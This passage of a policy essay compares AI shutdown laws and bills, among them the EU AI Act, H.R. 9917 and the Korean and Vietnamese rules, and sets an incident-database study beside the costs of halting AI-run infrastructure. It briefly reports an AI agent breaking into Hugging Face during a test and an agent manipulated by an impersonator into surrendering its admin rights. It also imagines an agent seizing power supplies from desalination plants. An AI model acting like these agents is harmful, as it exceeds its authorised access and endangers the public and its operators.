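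The clause at least acknowledged that a handover takes time, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not. But "reasonable" could mean as fast as the industry normally manages or fast enough to prevent harm. If most small waterworks need an hour to call in someone who can dose chlorine by hand, an hour might be reasonable by industry custom, even though overdosed water reaches the outlet in 12 minutes.

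The deleted text was clearer than Article 14 about what should happen after a shutdown. It established who would have control next and required the service to continue, without setting a duration. "Human control" would still have been the wrong fallback for a process that needs a correction every few seconds. The duty to keep running without the AI was more sensible, because a plant could have met it with a conventional controller.

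### Who may order a stop elsewhere

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, contained similar language about disruption to infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it that September. In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Korea and Vietnam already have shutdown provisions in force.

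| Provision | Who may stop what | How fast | What to preserve or keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers had to be able to shut down training, the model and every derivative they controlled | "Promptly" | Nothing, but developers had to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure |
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order large AI companies to stop a model or cut off users after a serious incident | No deadline for the stop itself | The model's weights and operating data |
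| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency may require developers, users and providers to activate an emergency shutdown | No deadline, but imminent harm to life or body is enough to act on | Nothing |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities may require suspension or recall | "Promptly" for developers and providers | Nothing, but deployers and users must record the incident |

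H.R. 9917 covers companies that offer a model to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. A water company that rents such a model has no duties under the bill.

The bill's process is also slower than its name suggests. It requires preserving the model, notifying users and confirming that the stop has happened "as soon as practicable". Companies have 15 days to report an incident. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult two other officials and determine that an incident has already occurred. This process could work for a model that misbehaves for weeks across thousands of customers, but it is too slow for a waterworks that has 12 minutes to act.

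When writing the general rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require a way to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The company must tell users about the order "to the extent practicable", so the operators of a plant that ran on the model might hear of the stop after it had happened.

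Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

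In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Broadband Breakfast describes another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. That list does not include shutdown functions, so a state could probably still revive Montana's clause.

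Korea's Article 60 allows an earlier stop than H.R. 9917, because an agency doesn't have to wait for an incident. It also applies to users of the technology, so an agency could order the water company to act. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause, which might include evidence that the stop would endanger people. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order a company to use one it never built. A newer Korean AI law funds research into how to implement emergency shutdowns.

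Of the national laws in a survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete in assigning duties to stop an AI system. But that law, in force since March 2026, only requires deployers to record an incident, report it and help fix it, so in a plant, the people closest to the danger would have the weakest duty.

Only seven of the forty contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's. Of these, Perez finds that only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, ending a licence or ordering a company to correct a violation. The count makes such rules look rarer than they are, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots and several others are voluntary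 company policies. Counting the chatbot laws as one gives seven of 28. The survey does not include Montana's Act. The survey's more useful finding is that none of the forty specifies the sequence for stopping a system or who may authorise its return to service.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. Using a summary and up to eight reports per incident, each model recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled some disagreements personally and the rest by rules set in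 advance. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

In 972 of these cases, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Companies, regulators, courts and platforms stopped it in 209 of the other 241, and a technical cut-off inside the system did so in only 32. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but according to Perez, the legal authority for it was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126.

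The pattern reversed for gaps involving physical harm, where technology was missing in 51 of 64. It was also missing in 30 of the 35 gaps involving systems that act with little supervision. Giving an official the power to order a stop would therefore do little for such systems unless the law also required a way to carry out the order.

However, the 51 physical cases are varied. Eighteen involved chatbots, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. A system can also lack a technology and still have a stop control. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. Perez counts this as a technical gap because the car could not detect the hazard in time, but the driver had a brake pedal throughout, so a law requiring a stop button would have changed nothing.

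The coding has other weaknesses. In 80 percent of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but two coders who guessed at random in the right proportions would agree about 65 percent of the time. The models agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop was possible. Perez also checked 24 cases in which the models had agreed, chosen mainly for their difficulty, and changed the coding of five.

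The definition of a stop is also hard to apply evenly. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete is not supposed to count. Perez records no stop for a security robot that hit a small child in a shopping centre, although the centre withdrew its robots within days. Yet Uber's suspension of its test programme after the fatal crash in Tempe counts as a stop.

The 80 percent figure is still a fairly robust description of the database. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 percent had no stop. But the database will rarely include cases where an operator switched off a faulty controller before it did any harm, so the figure can't show how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain, partly because one coding rule treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The breakdown by type of harm was not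 part of the original plan, and its result for physical harm is based on only 64 cases.

### The case for a shutdown duty, and its critics

Supporters of H.R. 9917 quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems, and that Congress should address this before a crisis. They also compare a shutdown capability to brakes, arguing that it would let companies deploy AI faster and in riskier settings. The incident data partly support the first argument, at least for physical systems. Engineers can't improvise a missing control during an emergency, and a company that profits from keeping a system running has little reason to build one unprompted.

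A dedicated law could also make government intervention fairer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. H.R. 9917 would give companies 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to challenge it in court. The stop would stay in force during the Secretary's review.

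*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger the infrastructure they are meant to protect. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The comparison is only partly fair, because H.R. 9917 leaves the controls with the company and gives the government the power to issue orders. But a control that can cut off every customer at once would attract attackers no matter who held it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name.

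Companies can reduce this danger by checking who sent a stop command, but the check takes extra time. Perez therefore also proposes a manual control on AI-run equipment that anyone present could use without a password. This would work well for an AI-controlled oven, but in a refinery the control would have to start a safe shutdown sequence or summon a qualified operator.

Unnecessary stops can also be expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, but the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez suggests that orders to stop AI systems should state the conditions for resuming and expire after a short period unless the authorities renew them.

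Montana's deleted duties would have imposed a different cost, because companies would have had to keep people or equipment ready to replace the AI. Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored the bill, told Pluribus News that most states were moving in the wrong direction on AI and making things "unfair to business". A small water company could reasonably complain about paying for a fallback it might never use, but it could have avoided the duties by using AI only for advice, since they would have applied only to companies that let an AI control the plant.

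### Running the service after the halt

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the export-control order. It had been public for only three days when the order came, so few customers can have depended on it. A similar order against a model that had run pumps for three years would be much harder for its users to cope with.

Suppose a waterworks needed one extra person on duty at all times to replace the model. Covering 19 days would take 57 eight-hour shifts, which would require at least five people working five shifts a week. If the company had cut those jobs when it installed the AI, it would have to find staff at the same time as every other plant that used the model, so it could not count on borrowing them from a neighbouring plant.

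The timing of an order also matters. The FAA's 2019 order grounding the 737 MAX took effect at once but, as Perez notes, let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. H.R. 9917 does not explicitly make a similar allowance for a plant in the middle of a process. An order under it could give a chemical plant a few hours to shut down in sequence, or let a waterworks switch to its backup first, unless the model itself was putting people in danger. Without such a delay, a correct stop could create a new hazard, as shutting down the locomotive did at Lac-Mégantic.

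The plant and cockpit record suggests what operators would find difficult, but it can't be used to predict how many would cope, because those crews took over from other kinds of automation. The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had kept more of their handling skill than of their ability to think ahead, and the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the state of a reactor whose controls still worked. On the first night without the AI, waterworks staff might manage the valves well enough but misjudge what was already in the pipes. They would usually have more time than a pilot to correct the mistake, since stored water changes slowly.

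Sometimes the service has already failed by the time anyone stops the AI. Perez imagines an agent that takes electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Even after someone stopped the agent, the plants would need days to recover. Israel depends on desalination in this way, and in early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of its desalination capacity.

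Perez proposes requiring utilities, hospitals and banks to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, with the level set for each sector. Existing US rules on health data, electricity and banking cover emergencies and recovery, but according to Perez none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. Montana's deleted policy would have required something close to this for infrastructure and made deployers test it.

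Requiring a minimum level of service is more realistic than requiring full service, since people running a plant by hand will probably be slower and waste more energy. For the waterworks, the rule could specify how much safe water the company must supply and for how many days. To test whether it can meet that requirement, the company could switch the AI off for a whole night shift, with the usual staff on duty and the automatic safety systems on, and measure the chlorine and the flow. One night would not show how the staff would perform in the third week, so the company would also need a rota with enough trained people to last that long.
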